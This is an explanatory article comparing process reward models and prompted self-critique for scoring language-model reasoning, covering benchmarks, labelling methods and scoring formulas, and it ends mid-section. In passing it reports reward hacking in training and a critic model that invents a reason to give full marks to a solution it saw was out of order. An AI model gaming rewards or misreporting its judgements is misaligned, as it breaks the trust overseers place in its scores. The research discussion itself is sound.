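# Process reward models and prompted self-critique: two ways of scoring a model's reasoning

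## What are the two ways of scoring reasoning?

A large language model given a hard problem usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, and two kinds of system can read and score that text. A process reward model (PRM) is a language model trained on solutions with graded steps to score each step of a new solution. A step is a part of the solution that a reader can judge separately, usually a line or a paragraph. A prompted critic is a general language model that has not been trained for this task but is given the solution and instructed to find the errors. If the critic is the same model that wrote the solution, this is called self-critique.

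Most of the evidence on these methods comes from mathematics, where checking only the final answer takes less work than scoring the reasoning. A few lines of code can compare the answer with the key. Where there is no key, an outcome reward model (ORM) can score the solution instead. Developers train an ORM to give a whole solution a single score based on whether its final answer is right.

### Right answers with wrong working

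Models often reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which checking only the answer misses. For *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians mark the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions by open models of that year. Among the solutions with the right final answer, the mathematicians found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 18.8% of those for MATH (competition problems). The rates were higher on two harder datasets, at 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

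Models have improved a great deal since then, but their correct answers still sometimes come with flawed reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. The labels mark the first false claim in a solution, whether or not the conclusion depended on it. The study also gave eight checking models the certified right answer. This raised the share of flawed solutions they flagged by about 30 percentage points when the solution's answer was wrong, but there was no evidence that it helped when the answer was right and the error lay in the working.

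Solutions with faulty steps can also reach the right answer outside mathematics and physics. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) examined models answering questions from supplied documents and checked whether the documents supported each step. Of the solutions with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This figure is not a general rate, because the researchers deliberately picked test cases on which automated judges had disagreed.

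Even when the answer is right, flawed reasoning matters if the user wants the reasoning itself, as with a proof, or if developers use right answers to choose which solutions a model should learn from. It may not matter for a quiz. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an early OpenAI study of PRMs, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) call solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning false positives. An ORM learns to approve them because the answer-checker did. The study also notes that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking one wrong gives little information and the ORM has to infer where the error is. The researchers expect that more complex fields will often have no easily checked answer.

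The basic distinction is between one score for the outcome and a score for each step. *VersaPRM* (2025) formally defines a process reward model (PRM) as returning k numbers between 0 and 1 for a solution of k steps, where the i-th number rates the correctness of the i-th step.

### A worked example

One problem in the ProcessBench dataset is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, wrote a four-step solution, with the steps numbered from 0 in the dataset.

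Step 0 states that cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 correctly subtracts 360 from 568 to get cos 208°. Because 208 is outside the permitted range, step 2 uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). Step 3 then gets cos 28°, since cosine has the same value at an angle and at its negative.

The claim in step 2 is false because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ, and the solution dropped the minus sign. It should have used cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives the right answer, 360 − 208 = 152.

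An outcome check compares 28 with 152 and can only mark the solution wrong. A PRM takes the problem and the solution together and outputs a number at the end of each step, with no written explanation. For steps 0, 1 and 2, a good PRM might return 0.97, 0.95 and 0.08 (invented figures). Anyone who treats scores under 0.5 as errors will identify step 2 as the first mistake.

A working PRM would also score step 3, but the right score is unclear because step 3 applies a true fact about cosine to a false premise. This is why ProcessBench tests only whether a model can find the earliest error. Lightman and colleagues also labelled nothing beyond the first wrong step, partly so that marking the steps would take their human labellers about as much work as judging the whole solution.

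A prompted critic gets the same problem, the solution in numbered paragraphs, and an instruction to return the number of the first paragraph with an error. Zheng and colleagues print the critique of this case by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from November 2024. The model checks the paragraphs in order and accepts the first two. It does not immediately accept or reject the symmetry claim, but goes through some identities and then tests the claim with θ = 30°. It finds that the cosine of 150° is −√3/2, the negative of the cosine of 30°. The critique ends with the correct identity and the final answer "2".

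Both methods found the same step, but their outputs differ. The critic gives an objection that a reader can check, for example by trying 30° on a calculator, but it takes several hundred words of generated text. The PRM's score of 0.08 is quick to produce and easy to sort, but it comes with no reasoning that a reader could dispute. Each kind of output can be partly converted into the other. A cut-off turns PRM scores into a verdict, though somebody has to choose it. For PRMs whose scores have no built-in cut-off, Zheng and colleagues tuned one on GSM8K, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports tuning it on MATH. Running a critic several times and counting how many runs object turns its verdicts into a score.

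### From step scores to one score

Comparing whole solutions requires a single score for each one, so the step scores must be combined. Taking the minimum of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.08 gives 0.08, and multiplying them gives about 0.074. Averaging them gives about 0.67, which is fairly high for a solution with a fatal error.

According to *The Critical Horizon* (2026), the sum of the step scores corresponds to the expected number of correct steps, and the product corresponds to the probability that all the steps are correct. That probability is usually what matters in a chain of deductions, so Lightman and colleagues use the product. They also tried using the lowest step score, which made little difference. Their PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. The product has a slight bias against long solutions. If every step scores 0.97, the product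 is 0.86 for five steps and 0.54 for twenty, while the minimum is 0.97 in both cases.

Researchers still combine step scores in different ways. In its 2026 experiments, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the product for PRMs that work as yes-or-no classifiers and the minimum for those with real-valued scores. Neither suits some PRMs trained with Monte Carlo estimation, a common way of labeling steps that rates each one by how often fresh continuations from it reach the right final answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out that scores learned from such labels are forecasts of whether the final answer will be right. Multiplying them makes no sense because they are overlapping forecasts of the same event, and the team got better selections by using only the last step's score.

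They also found that in four open PRMs (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM), the lowest score fell on the final step, which normally contains the answer, in over 40% of solutions. Since the lowest score dominates both the minimum and the product, these models were to a fair extent grading the answer, as an ORM does. Prompted critics can also go through every step and still end up grading the answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a model marking a solution whose steps are out of order. The model solves the problem itself, confirms the final answer and misses the scrambled order. In a second case, the model notices that the order is reversed but makes up a reason to award full marks anyway.

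### What the scores are for

The simplest use is choosing among finished solutions. In best-of-N, a model writes N solutions to a problem and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The 78.2% above comes from this procedure, with 1,860 solutions per problem. An ORM can also do this, because best-of-N needs only one number per solution.

Guided search uses the scorer while the model is still working on the solution. On the cosine problem, the system would let the model reach 208°, ask for several versions of the next step, drop the one that scores 0.08 and continue from the best of the others. Checking the final answer can't help at that point because the model hasn't produced one yet.

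The scores can also serve as rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces solutions and receives a reward for each, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-reward behaviour more likely. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewarding final answers and rewarding steps. A reward for the right final answer is reliable if the checker is trustworthy, but it arrives once per solution and doesn't show which steps helped. Step scores give much more frequent feedback, but they come from a learned model that makes errors, and the model in training may learn to exploit them. Raising the score this way, without improving what it was meant to measure, is called reward hacking. A scorer's mistake spoils only one answer in best-of-N, whereas in training the model can learn to repeat whatever earned the undeserved reward.

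### Measuring the scorer

To test a scorer one needs solutions in which the first error, if there is one, is already known. That yields two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions for which the scorer names exactly the right step, and the other is the share of correct solutions that it passes. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "F1" usually combines precision and recall, which are different quantities.) With a and b for the two accuracies:

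F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Researchers prefer the harmonic mean, or F1, to a plain average because it stays close to the weaker accuracy. For example, Zheng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a 2024 mathematics model, as a prompted critic on the OlympiadBench part of their dataset. It was right on 19.5% of the flawed solutions and 97.3% of the correct ones. The plain average is 58.4, which seems passable even though the critic failed on about four in five flawed solutions. The harmonic mean is 2 × 19.5 × 97.3 / (19.5 + 97.3) = 32.5. A scorer that approved everything would get an F1 of zero.

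Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also from 2024, made the opposite mistake on the same problems and did no better. It marked almost every solution as flawed, passing only 2.7% of the correct ones. It identified the faulty step in 27.1% of the flawed solutions, and its F1 was below 5. A low F1 alone does not show whether a scorer accepts too many solutions or rejects too many, so the two accuracies are useful when a study reports them.

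### Two choices that look like one

Choosing between a process reward model (PRM) and a prompted critic involves two separate choices, which are whether to use a scorer trained for the task and whether the scorer should write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| | Gives a verdict only | Writes out its reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to score steps | Discriminative PRM | Generative PRM |
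| No training for the task | Prompted critic told to reply with a bare verdict | Prompted critic as normally used |

A discriminative PRM, like the one in the cosine example, gives each step a number without an explanation. A generative PRM has learned to write out its checking before it labels a step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as thinking and then judging. The score is often the probability the model gives to "yes" as against "no" after writing the check. On step 2 of the cosine solution, a generative PRM might write an objection very like QwQ's, but the two models gained the ability to write it in different ways.

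The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) counts general models with no extra training as generative PRMs. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses "generative" for a PRM that writes no explanation and only predicts a token marking the step as correct or not, which the grid above classes as a discriminative PRM.

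The distinction matters because many comparisons are between scorers that differ in both training and writing. The PRMs in ProcessBench are trained to score steps and give scores without writing out their reasoning, while its critics have no such training and write at length. When one group does better, we can't tell from the result alone whether the training or the writing made the difference. Zheng and colleagues attribute the critics' advantage to reasoning before judging, which a generative PRM can also do.

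Self-critique is prompted critique in which the model judges its own solution, so it has no separate cell. It can happen unintentionally. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote 124 of the 1,000 OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench, so a small part of its score of 32.5 on them comes from judging its own work.

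## What does it take to train a process reward model?

To train a discriminative PRM, developers make a small change to a language model's last layer, then train the model on a large set of solutions with step labels. The training run can be fairly short. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a PRM from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general model from 2024, in about four and a quarter hours on eight H200 chips. Getting the labels is the hard part, and the methods below differ mainly in where the labels come from.

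### Turning a language model into a scorer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. The model's last layer, the word-prediction head, turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team replaced this head in a Qwen2.5-Math model with two small layers that turn the hidden state into a single number. They trained the model to produce this number only at the last token of each reasoning step.

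A hidden state depends only on the text so far, so the score for a step reflects the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself, but nothing later. One pass through the solution therefore produces all the scores. With x for the problem and s₁, …, s_t for the first t steps, the score of step t is

r_t = σ(f(x, s₁, …, s_t))

where f is the raw output of the new head and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes it between 0 and 1. The step label y_t is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Over the T labelled steps of a solution, training lowers a quantity called the binary cross-entropy:

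L = −(1/T) Σ_t [ y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t) ]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given step. If the label is 1, the loss is −log r_t, which is near zero for a high score and grows quickly as the score falls. If the label is 0, the loss is −log(1 − r_t), which is near zero for a low score and grows quickly as the score rises. In the cosine example, the labels for steps 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1 and 0. The invented scores of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.08 give losses of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, or about 0.06 on average. If the false step had scored 0.90, its loss would have been 2.30 and the average 0.79. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over the whole dataset.

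Zhang and colleagues left out every step after the first one labelled wrong.

Replacing the word-prediction head is common but not necessary. Lightman and colleagues kept theirs and trained the model to predict one extra token after each step, standing for "positive", "negative" or "neutral", so they could use an ordinary language-model training pipeline. They still needed low learning rates (small adjustments at each update) to keep training stable, because classifying steps is so different from predicting text. A generative PRM such as ThinkPRM also has to keep the head, because it writes out its checks.

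### Human labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first careful comparison of step labels with answer labels in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They found that the two kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers on grade-school problems. They concluded that if only the answer matters, outcome feedback is the better choice because it needs less labelling. If the reasoning also has to be right, they recommend process feedback or something that approximates it. Their example is education, where the steps are of interest in themselves.

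Lightman and colleagues returned to the question in 2023 with a stronger model (the base version of GPT-4), harder problems from the MATH dataset and far more human labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team started with nearly 1.1 million labels, then removed quality-control items and steps that a labeller could not finish.

Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A positive step had to be correct and make progress, while neutral covered doubtful cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea. The neutral label let the researchers wait until they used the scores to decide how to count these steps, and counting them as positive worked best. Labellers could see the right final answer but not a worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to push them towards one method. To join the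 main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers kept adding test questions during the work and dropped labellers whose quality fell too far.

In the first phase, labellers judged several alternative versions of each step. Many of the alternatives were repetitive, and labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. This phase produced only about 5% of the data. In the second phase, labellers received whole solutions and checked each one up to the first wrong step.

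The team also chose which solutions to show them. A solution with an obvious blunder teaches the PRM little that it doesn't already know. So the researchers picked solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They retrained the PRM with the new labels and repeated this over ten rounds. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in this way was worth about 2.6 times as much data as choosing at random. (Retraining the model that does the choosing, which the team also tried in the simulation, made the process unstable and brought no gain.)

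In best-of-N on MATH, the PRM reached 78.2%. An ORM did slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and the PRM beat both by a margin that grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions each, the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. The exams came out after OpenAI had compiled the model's pretraining data, so the model is unlikely to have seen the questions.

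However, the ORM's training set was about ten times larger than the PRM's and contained randomly sampled solutions, while the PRM's consisted mostly of hard-to-spot failures. To isolate the effect of the labels, Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM in place of human labellers and trained much smaller models on identical solutions. Step labels beat whole-solution labels at every dataset size, even when the whole-solution labels also came from the large PRM and so didn't reward correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. This is the stronger evidence for step labels, though a model supplied the labels. In the same experiment, a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels gave similar performance, which may explain why the 2022 result looked different.

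The PRM800K team also moved 4,500 of the MATH test problems into the training set and kept 500 for testing. Many later papers test models on those 500 problems, usually called MATH-500.

### Labels from repeated attempts

Few groups can afford to collect hundreds of thousands of human judgements. Math-Shepherd, a method from late 2023, gets its labels from Monte Carlo estimation instead, in which a language model called the completer finishes the solution several times from each step. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, write the estimate for step t as

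ĉ_t = (1/k) Σ_i J(r_i, a*)

where r_1, …, r_k are the k continuations, a* is the right answer, and J is 1 when a continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the completer continues the cosine solution from step 1, the correct cos 208°, and 3 of 8 attempts arrive at 152. The fraction 3/8 = 0.375 can serve directly as a soft label. A hard label turns the fraction into a yes or no, and under the usual rule any success at all counts as yes, so this step gets a 1.

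Step 1 is entirely correct, but it scores only 0.375 because the score estimates the chance that this particular completer reaches the right answer from there. A step's label can therefore be wrong in either direction. After the false identity in step 2, a good completer might correct the missing minus sign and reach 152, which would give the false step a hard label of 1. On a hard problem, a weak completer might have only a 5% chance of success from a correct step. All eight attempts will then fail about two times in three, and the correct step will get a label of 0.

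Zhang and colleagues describe this as the difference between a PRM, which should judge the current step, and a value model, which predicts the final outcome. Such predictions can help in choosing which partial solution to continue, but they are the wrong training signal for a model meant to find mistakes.

Ding and colleagues measured how often the labels are wrong. They ran Monte Carlo estimation on the human-labelled solutions in ProcessBench, with eight continuations per step, and compared the first error it identified with the one the mathematicians had marked. They report a noise ratio of 56.2% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completer and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct (both 2024 models). Labels that put the error too early were concentrated on problems the completer rarely solves. For the Qwen model, labels that put the error too late were concentrated on problems the model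 usually solves, where it can recover from a mistake.

A made-up but fairly typical job gives an idea of the computing bill. Suppose a team wants to label 100,000 solutions of eight steps, with eight continuations per step and an average of 300 tokens per continuation:

100,000 × 8 × 8 × 300 = 1.92 billion tokens

That is 6.4 million attempts to finish a problem. Zhang and colleagues built one dataset of 3 million samples with eight continuations per step. With the other figures unchanged, that would take 57.6 billion tokens.

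OmegaPRM, introduced by Luo and colleagues in 2024, reduces the work by searching for the first error instead of testing every step. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes it as a divide-and-conquer form of Monte Carlo tree search. Each test roughly halves the number of steps left to search. Suppose an eight-step solution has a wrong answer, and the search starts by testing step 4. If some continuation from there succeeds, the search moves later and tests step 6. If every continuation from step 6 fails, the search places the first error at step 5 or 6, and a test of step 5 settles which. These three tests use 24 continuations, where testing every step would take 64. If every solution in the example needed three tests, the total would fall from 1.92 billion tokens to 720 million. The saving would be greater for longer solutions, since doubling the number of steps adds only one test.

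In tree search, the algorithm keeps partial solutions as branches and uses the results so far to decide where to explore next. Ding and colleagues found this awkward at scale because each move has to wait for the results of earlier ones, which makes it hard to run many in parallel, and storing the trees takes a lot of memory. They went back to plain Monte Carlo estimation and tried to reduce the computation it wastes. For problems that the completer usually solves, their method, SCAN, counts every step of a solution with the right answer as correct, without further testing. It runs continuations only for wrong solutions to these problems, and stops testing at the first step from which every attempt fails.

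SCAN also gives the two steps before the estimated error soft labels instead of a confident 1, because the estimated error tends to come slightly after the real one. It divides the success rate of those steps by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a rate of 0.375 becomes 0.75 if the completer solves the problem half the time. This keeps a weak completer from making every step look doubtful.

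With completers of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SCAN produced 197,000 samples in 374.5 GPU-hours, or 47 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. It reportedly used 6% of the inference compute of ordinary Monte Carlo estimation. A PRM trained on this data reached an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 of a PRM trained from the same base model on PRM800K. On the OlympiadBench problems, the SCAN model found the error in more of the flawed solutions (44.2% against 35.7%) but passed only 47.8% of the correct ones, compared with 87.3% for the PRM800K model. In a small check by error type, SCAN's PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors.

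Ding and colleagues concede that their labels miss errors in solutions that reach the right answer, because their method assumes that every step in such solutions is correct. No amount of sampling fixes this. The method also can't work without an answer key.

### Labels from a prompted critic

The third common way to get step labels is to prompt a large model, the critic, to read each solution and mark its steps. Zhang and colleagues compared this with the other two sources in January 2025 by training the same 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on each kind of label. Their critic was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The table gives each PRM's average F1 for finding errors on ProcessBench and its average accuracy over seven benchmarks when it picks one of eight solutions.

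| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding errors (F1) | Best-of-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Prompted critic | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo, the team's own | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

Training on human labels gave the best error detection with the least data, while training on Monte Carlo labels gave the worst with more than three times as much. The human labels covered only MATH problems, yet their advantage was greatest on the harder datasets. On OlympiadBench, the F1 was 50.7 with human labels, 39.4 with the critic's labels and 19.4 with the team's Monte Carlo labels. Monte Carlo labels led only on the easy GSM8K problems.

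The comparison between the critic and Monte Carlo estimation is cleaner than the comparison with PRM800K, because both methods labelled the same 860,000 solutions. PRM800K has different problems and solutions, and its makers chose solutions that were hard to judge. Some of its lead may come from that choice rather than from human labelling.

In the last column the order nearly reverses, with the team's Monte Carlo labels first. The differences are small, and none of the four PRMs beat majority voting's 66.2%. Best-of-8 also rewards the forecasting that Monte Carlo labels teach, because a program checks only the chosen solution's final answer. A PRM gets no credit for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty working, and may lose a point. ProcessBench has 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in 1.2% of them,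 and the one trained on human labels found it in 28.2%.

The Qwen team then combined the two automatic sources with a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the critic and the Monte Carlo estimate agree on where the first error is. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on those found errors about as well as one trained on all the critic's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. The filter probably works because the two sources fail for different reasons. A critic is no more likely to overlook a mistake because a completer can repair it. The filter reduces only the amount of training data, because the team still has to produce both kinds of label for every solution before discarding most of them.

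Hard and soft labels performed about equally on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. The best rule for hard labels was the most lenient one, which marks a step as correct after a single success. Results got worse as the team raised the cut-off, for example to at least 3 successes in 8. This fits the earlier point about recovery. A low success rate often means that the problem is hard for the completer, while complete failure is better evidence that something has gone wrong.

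The released model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained on a larger filtered set and reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the critic that helped label its data, has ten times as many parameters but scored 61.2 when prompted to do the same test. The critic's labels alone would not have been enough for the PRM to outscore it, as the 46.5 in the table shows.

Even so, such a PRM is partly a distilled prompted critic, meaning that training has copied some of a large model's judgement into a smaller, faster one. Ding and colleagues therefore list these PRMs separately, and point out that the method depends on having a large model because only large models are good critics. The 73.5 against 61.2 result is weak evidence that PRMs can replace prompted critics, since training this PRM required one. If the critic consistently misjudges some kind of step, the filter removes the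 mistake only where the Monte Carlo estimate disagrees.

No such judgement is needed for steps that a program can translate into formal logic. FOVER, for example, takes its labels from formal verification tools such as Z3 and Isabelle, according to the survey by Zheng and colleagues.

### Doing without step labels

An implicit PRM gets step scores out of a model trained only on whether final answers are right. Yuan and colleagues proposed this in 2024, and it depends on writing the ORM in a particular form. Take two copies of a language model, keep one fixed as a reference (π_ref) and train the other (π). Define the score of a complete solution y to problem x as

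R(y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where β is a constant that sets the scale. The score is positive if the trained copy finds the solution more probable than the reference does. One way to train it is with the same cross-entropy as before, applied once per solution: σ(R(y)) should be near 1 if the answer is right and near 0 if it is wrong.

A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each part given the parts before. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the solution's score splits into one term per step:

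R(y) = Σ_t β log [ π(s_t | x, s₁, …, s_(t−1)) / π_ref(s_t | x, s₁, …, s_(t−1)) ]

Each term is the reward for its step and is calculated without step labels. If the trained copy assigns a step one-twentieth of the probability that the reference model does, the step's reward is β log(1/20), or about −3β.

It is less obvious that these terms should mean anything, since any sum can be split up. The justification comes from the running total of the first t terms, Q_t. Imagine the reference model finishing the solution from step t in every possible way, and average e^(R/β) over those endings, weighted by how probable the reference finds each one. Since e^(R/β) is just π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), the reference's probabilities for the endings cancel. That leaves the trained copy's probabilities for all possible endings, which add up to 1, times the ratio for the steps already written. Hence

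Q_t = β log E[ e^(R(y)/β) ]

with the average E taken over the reference model's endings. The running total is thus a kind of average of the final scores still reachable from step t, and a step's reward is the change in that average. Monte Carlo estimation gets at something similar by actually sampling the endings. The implicit PRM avoids the sampling bill, but it also inherits the ambiguity between a correct step and a promising one. It has to run both copies of the model to produce a score, too.

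Results for implicit PRMs depend a lot on the test. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of EurusPRM, a 7-billion-parameter implicit PRM, on ProcessBench. Both had an F1 of about 31, close to PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, and each accepted as correct at most a fifth of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. In best-of-8, the better version scored 62.0%, well below majority voting, when the team multiplied the step scores. Ding and colleagues used the lowest step score instead, on different benchmarks, and it scored slightly higher than majority voting (69.2% against 68.7%).

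Implicit PRMs still need an answer key. Gadetsky and colleagues removed that as well in May 2026. Their unsupervised PRM starts from the idea that a language model's probabilities already contain a judgement about each step. They insert a plus sign after every step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, and look at how probable the model finds those signs. With p_t⁺ and p_t⁻ for the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t, the score for a first error at step j is

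S(j) = log p_1⁺ + … + log p_(j−1)⁺ + log p_j⁻

On the cosine solution, the model would compare "+ + −" with "+ −", "+ + +" and so on. Judging one solution at a time is not very reliable, so the researchers string several marked solutions together and have the model judge each one given those before it, much as a person marking exams gets more consistent after a few papers. They then train a PRM to choose error positions that make the joint score high. Because the joint score can also become very high if every solution has the same label regardless of its errors, the researchers added a correction.

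Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct computed the scores and was also the starting point for the PRM, which was trained on PRM800K's solutions with the labels removed. Training took about five and a half hours, a little over an hour longer than the supervised run. On the four parts of ProcessBench, the PRM's F1 was between 8 and 14 points higher than that of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judging each solution separately. The mean of the four published figures is about 48 for the PRM and about 37 for the separate judgements. That baseline is a prompted critic in its weakest form, because it reads off the probabilities of plus and minus and writes no reasoning. The PRM's average is also well below the 56.5 of the smaller PRM trained on PRM800K's labels.

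In best-of-8, the unsupervised PRM scored 60.1%. Nine supervised or implicit PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including one built the same way but with human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues take this as evidence that a PRM can be useful without locating errors precisely. It may also mean that this test hardly distinguishes between PRMs, as the Qwen team's results suggested. As a reward in reinforcement learning, the unsupervised PRM was less prone to reward hacking than the one built with human labels, but the researchers have not established why.

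They acknowledge that the method needs a scoring model with a long context and enough ability to judge the steps. Another worry is that the model receives no outside correction. If it wrongly accepts that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), other solutions with the same mistake may only reinforce the error.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, published in September, take a less radical approach. They use a small number of human step labels and a larger number of outcome labels. An ordinary PRM has no good way of combining them, because its loss treats each step separately and a right answer doesn't show which steps were right. Their model links the steps. At each point the reasoning is either valid or contains an unresolved error. For every step the model predicts a break probability α_t, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability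 β_t, that it fixes an earlier error (this β_t has nothing to do with the constant β above). If p_t is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

p_t = p_(t−1) (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) β_t

Suppose p is 0.95 before the false identity, and this step gets a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.05. Then p drops to about 0.10. If the next step corrects the sign error and gets a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.02, p climbs back to about 0.82. Newer reasoning models often correct themselves, but PRM800K can provide few examples of this because its labellers stopped at the first error.

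Step labels train p_t wherever they exist, and the outcome label trains the last p. Since that last p depends on every break and repair before it, the outcome label also adjusts the predictions for earlier steps. Blocking only this effect lowered guided-search accuracy by 6.7 points and the ProcessBench score by 4.0.

Their main model, built on Qwen3-4B from 2025, was trained on a random 20% of PRM800K, with three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. It scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, against 58.3 with the step labels alone and 56.2 with the outcome labels alone. In a guided search that kept four partial solutions and tried twelve continuations of each, it helped a Qwen3-1.7B model solve 79.8% of MATH-500, compared with 75.8% using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Part of that gap may come from the newer base model. The reward model's size also matters, since the same method on Qwen3-1.7B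 reached only 70.0%. In best-of-N, their model barely beat the Qwen2.5 PRM, at 74.4% against 74.1%. When its scores were used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the trained model averaged 65.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 63.3% using the Qwen2.5 PRM.

The method reduces the need for human step labels but doesn't remove it. Its outcome labels also depend on more than an answer-checker. They come from a dataset whose makers used a language model as a judge to filter out doubtful cases, so here too the training data depends partly on a prompted critic.

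## How does a prompted critic work, and can a model judge its own reasoning?

A prompted critic needs no step labels or training run. Someone writes an instruction, a program adds the problem and the solution, and a general model writes a critique. The wording of the instruction determines what counts as an error, whereas the makers of a PRM decide this when they collect labels.

### From solution to verdict

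A program first divides the solution into numbered steps. The simplest rule starts a new step at every blank line, but one paragraph may contain three deductions and the next only "Now we simplify". A language model can divide the solution instead. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 divide about 29,000 worked solutions into steps and told it to change nothing else. Without that instruction, a model could correct a mistake while dividing the text, before the critic checked the solution.

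The instruction then has to define what counts as an error. "Find the errors" doesn't specify, for example, whether to count a valid deduction from a false premise or a true statement that leads nowhere. The instruction should also allow "no error" as a reply. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built critics that had to produce a critique even of a perfect answer, so they used a separate yes-or-no question to decide whether to ask for one.

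Next comes an instruction to check each step in order and then give the number of the first wrong step, or an agreed value such as −1 if every step passes. The check has to come before the number so that the verdict can depend on the reasons. Reasons given after the verdict may only justify it.

Finally, a program looks for the number in an agreed place, such as a pair of brackets. If it isn't there, the system has to run the critic again or count the reply as a failure. A study that counts such replies as failures measures the critic's formatting as well as its judgement.

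Numbered steps suit mathematics better than they do computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's code critics quote a passage of the program for each problem and attach a comment to that passage. This shows where each objection applies, so the program doesn't have to be divided into steps first.

### Turning a verdict into a number

Best-of-N and guided search need scores, and there are three common ways to get one from a critic.

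One is to ask a closed question and read off the probability of each reply. Saunders and colleagues asked whether an answer contained a flaw and used

score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This takes a single pass and gives a fine-grained score, but the model doesn't work through the step in writing before judging it. The model can instead write a check first, and the score is then the probability that its final word is "correct". But the written check usually points firmly to one verdict, which pushes the probability close to 0 or 1. The score also reflects only that one check, and a second might have reached a different verdict. Some commercial models don't give users access to these probabilities.

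A second way is to run the critic several times with random sampling and count the verdicts. On the cosine solution, suppose that five of eight runs name step 2, one names step 3 and two find no error. The share of runs that accept everything up to a given step can serve as that step's score. Steps 0 and 1 get 1, step 2 gets 3/8 = 0.375 and step 3 gets 2/8 = 0.25. These look like a PRM's scores, but they are coarse. Eight runs allow only nine values, and if the critic would accept a step half the time, the standard error is

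√(0.5 × 0.5 / 8) ≈ 0.18

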